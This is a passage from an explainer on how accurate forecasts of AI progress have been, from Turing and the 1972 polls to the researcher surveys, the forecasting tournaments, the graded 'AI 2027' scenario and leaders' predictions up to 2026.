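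The doubling every six months is an assumption, and limits on chips or experiments, or harder problems, could end it early. It also treats progress as a single quantity. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, but surpassing experts at every relevant task would include managing people and negotiating treaties. If those abilities kept improving at the old pace while mathematics and programming followed the fastest trend, AI could surpass the best experts at most relevant tasks by the end of 2027 but not at the last few until 2050.

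Kokotajlo expects such gaps to close quickly. He thinks that once AI does the research, limitations such as needing far more data than people do will "melt away", leaving systems that learn quickly from any kind of experience. Forecasters who think some skills take years of real-world practice have no reason to expect the gaps to close quickly, however fast AI research becomes.

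## How accurate have such forecasts been?

The earliest dates forecast for AI to surpass the best human experts at everything have passed without it happening, but later forecasts can't be scored yet. Forecasters have a longer record on narrower questions. In recent years they have mostly underestimated the growth of AI's test scores and revenue, but they correctly expected little effect so far on employment and economic output.

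### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would convince 30% of its judges that it was human in a short text conversation. Language models reached that mark in the 2020s, over 20 years late. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within 20 years. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

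These famous predictions were probably not typical of the field. When Michie polled computer scientists in 1972, the most common answer was more than 50 years. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who predict AI in public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts often differed by 50 years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) predicted it would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise improved the predictions. They also found little support for the popular theory that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

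Their comparison with failed predictions is limited, though, because until human-level AI exists, only predictions that set the date too early can fail. The 15 failures therefore can't show whether the later dates were any better. Someone who said "20 years" in 2010 may turn out to be right, but that wouldn't show much insight if people had been saying "20 years" since the 1950s.

### The 2016 survey and its repeat

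In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to winning at poker. The writer Scott Alexander graded the answers in June 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and was impressed. Six milestones had come earlier than the median answer, and six had come later or were overdue. Only one, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the respondents' 90% interval. The median answer for when AI would write a good high-school history essay was 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

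That success depends partly on how one summarises the answers. Alexander used the median, but Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gives a forecast of 2026 for the essay milestone. For the milestone about the board game Go, the median gives 2024 and the averaged curves give about 2034.

The Go forecast is also easy to misquote. In May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, the researchers predicted when AI would beat the best players after training on *only as many games as those players had played*. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games, whereas AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million against itself. The researchers were predicting how efficiently AI would learn, but leaving out the limit on games makes it sound as if they had overlooked AlphaGo.

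Some of the later dates now look much worse than they did in 2023. On the averaged curves, the researchers expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 2050. Systems that help to prove famous conjectures can presumably do that already. But the researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by early 2022, and in November 2026 Erdil was still predicting that robots would reach roughly human speed the following year. Their date was far too late for mathematics and too early for laundry, so no single correction would have fixed both forecasts.

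Grace's team repeated the survey in summer 2022, and this time the answers looked very inaccurate. Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the median answer, some of them before the survey, and none had come later. The respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but by Alexander's grading it had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

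Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet have been late when Alexander graded the respondents in 2023. That makes the score of nine early and none late weaker evidence against them than it seems. The stronger evidence is that eight of the nine milestones fell outside the respondents' 90% intervals.

Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task felt rather than predicting a date. If "hard but possible" always means six years, respondents would answer 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the six-year shift this habit would produce and the unchanged date expected from real prediction.

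### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress in the 18 months up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

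| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026; most others lower | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
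| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by end of 2027 | Claimed in September 2026 |

The last row contains the largest error. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that covered problems on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came after Todd wrote, fits the milestone better than the disputed Navier–Stokes result. A strict judge might still object that Alpöge chose the approach, but the median researcher's date was probably about 28 years too late.

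Armstrong and Sotala might have expected an error like this. They argued that people can predict progress fairly well when it depends on steady work, but not when it depends on insight. One of their examples of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Todd attributes his low forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, like the one in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's method. On such a curve, the gain in ability that lifts a score from 2% to 4% would lift another from 10% to 18%, or from 40% to 57%. Going from 2% to 40% takes about as much progress as going from 40% to 94%. A forecaster who adds the same number of percentage points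 each year will therefore predict far too small a rise from a low score.

Todd's comparison probably exaggerates how much the forecasts underestimated AI progress. He graded them in October, though several were for the end of 2026. A score that had already passed the forecast counted as a miss, but a score still below it had more than two months to catch up. He also argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the finding that people underestimate AI supports his own view. But the largest gaps, such as AI scoring 94% on FrontierMath when he expected 32%, are too big for either problem to explain.

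### Forecasts that came due on a fixed date

Questions that everybody grades on the same day avoid this bias. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, which ran the survey, reviewed predictions by 421 people for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports these results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
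| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cyber security) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They may have done better than Todd's groups because they were an unusual sample. The organisers recruited mostly through X and a newsletter, and half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. They also had to predict only a year ahead.

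In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made longer-range forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI: three tests of language models (in mathematics, general knowledge and reading) and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

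These four results are less independent than they look, since better language models contributed to all of them. The same forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Their errors on AI therefore don't come from a general tendency to underestimate technology.

Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule. The rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. It is less useful for predicting whether AI will surpass the best experts at every relevant task, because nobody has a trend line that covers all those tasks.

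### Revenue, jobs and output

Even people who expected rapid progress in AI underestimated how fast its revenue would grow. The revenue forecasts in the Epoch survey were too low by almost half. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that the forecasts would have been much too low even with the right one, because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

AI revenue can grow before AI has much effect on the economy, because a company may buy AI for thousands of employees before they produce anything more with it. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there has been none. This is a weak test of their skill, because "no large effect" was also the obvious guess. Still, it means that people can underestimate both benchmark results and sales without underestimating AI's wider economic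 effects.

### Grading "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project included many numerical predictions in its 2025 scenario so that it could check them later. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) found that progress on these measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace.

The results varied a lot between subjects. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. Also contrary to the scenario, AI did not become a bigger public concern on the survey the group had chosen, and China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort. Revenue was higher than forecast. In the scenario, the leading company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning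 at a rate of around $65 billion, according to Todd.

The overall grade depends on choices that another judge could make differently. The group got about 65% by averaging across categories. Averaging across individual predictions gave 75%, but almost half of those concerned computing power, which the group considers less informative. METR's time horizons were rising at 66% of the pace on a graph the group had published, but that graph contained an error, and they were rising at 104% of the pace the underlying model had predicted.

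One prediction went from a poor grade to a good one within months. The scenario predicted that AI would make progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Early grading found actual progress well behind this, partly because the scenario had started from too high a figure, as a METR experiment had found that AI tools slowed programmers down in early 2025. METR's October report on Anthropic then implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they are close enough that the prediction no longer looks bad.

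The scenario's most important prediction, that AI will go from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, can't be checked yet. Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, and that adding detail always makes a scenario less likely to come true. In 2021 Kokotajlo forecast the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that forecast almost entirely right. Two of the misses it lists, American limits on chip exports and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy, came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. But this assessment comes from Alexander, who helped to write "AI 2027".

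### What company leaders got wrong

Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly too optimistic fits their short-term predictions better than their most ambitious ones. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a graded list on the forum LessWrong, rates this as mostly false and notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. An OpenAI employee gave a 60% chance that one of the company's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did that year, but his forecast was off by about a year, while the median researcher's was off by decades.

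Leaders can also keep moving their dates. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that in 2023 Dario Amodei predicted something like AGI within two to three years, and that some 20 months later he was still saying two to three years. The commenter compares him to Elon Musk, who has been promising self-driving Teslas since 2015. That is a little unfair, because Amodei's 2023 prediction was of a model that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, a much lower standard than he used later. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in January 2025 he said AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That prediction can't be proved wrong until the end of 2027.

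Todd's correction doesn't help much with such long forecasts. If things take one to three times as long as leaders say, a three-year forecast means anything from three to nine years.

### Why forecasters go wrong

Forecasters improve when they quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI may wait decades to find out, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. Without that feedback, they can overreact to news. Alexander reports that the forecast on one Metaculus question about general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after the release of GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason and fell again in 2022, after papers that mostly confirmed what people already believed.

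The wording of a question affects forecasts for simple tasks as well as for HLMI. In 2016, when researchers were asked in what year AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do a certain kind of image classification, they said 2020. When asked how likely it was by 2026, they also said 50%, even though that date was six years later.

The choice of respondents can shift the result in either direction. AI Impacts found that researchers working on AGI were more optimistic than other AI researchers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Fortune (2025) that AI companies attract people who believe in current techniques. Forecasters can also misjudge the companies' incentives. Some who guessed too low on Cybench had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because good results in cybersecurity might attract scrutiny.

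Graders have to decide what vague predictions meant. Armstrong and Sotala turned every prediction into one date, usually the middle of any range. AI Impacts (2015) interpreted some of the same statements differently. It read a denial that AI would arrive by 2050 as a claim only that AI was unlikely by then, not as a prediction of a particular later year. A question in the 2022 tournament avoids this problem by asking whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Anyone can check the answer, but forecasters must also predict Bostrom's judgment.

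The choice of benchmarks may be the most important source of error in forecasting general superiority. A good benchmark needs tasks that are easy for a computer to grade, and these are also the easiest tasks to train AI on. Designers want a test that current systems fail but later ones might pass, because a score that stays at zero reveals little. Companies then work to raise their scores on the best-known tests. About half of the Epoch survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, where its organisers expected progress to matter most. None of these benchmarks measures how well AI can run a ministry or win over a hostile negotiator.

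### Should these errors bring the other dates forward?

Even if people underestimated AI at mathematics by decades, they may not be underestimating it at everything. Suppose a forecaster thought general superiority was 20 years away, then learned that benchmark scores were rising twice as fast as expected. If AI is improving twice as fast as expected at every relevant task, the wait falls to ten years. But if it is still improving at the expected pace on the hardest task, the wait is still 20 years, because AI has to surpass the experts at that task too. A forecaster who thinks these two cases are equally likely should bring the expected date forward by five years.

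The researchers' answers suggest that they misjudged the order of AI's milestones as well as its speed. They forecast HLMI for 2047 in the 2023 survey and a Millennium-level result for 2054 in the later one. If AI had progressed much faster than they expected at everything, HLMI should have come first. Instead, AI reached the mathematical milestone while it still couldn't do every job. But HLMI also requires cheap robots, so the lag may be in physical work.

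Skill at predicting benchmarks doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust either. In the Epoch survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 scores about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about future scores but disagree about what they mean. Erdil, for example, has expected HLMI much later than Lifland, partly because he considers benchmarks a poorer guide to it. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

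How far someone should revise a late forecast depends on why they made it. Someone who thought AI would need decades to produce original mathematics was wrong about that and should now expect general superiority sooner, but someone who expected AI to master mathematics early and management late has learned much less. Neither can safely treat the forecasters' poor record as evidence for their own view. Alexander warns that people often go from "nobody knows that it will be soon" to "it will be late", or the reverse, when the uncertainty allows for either.
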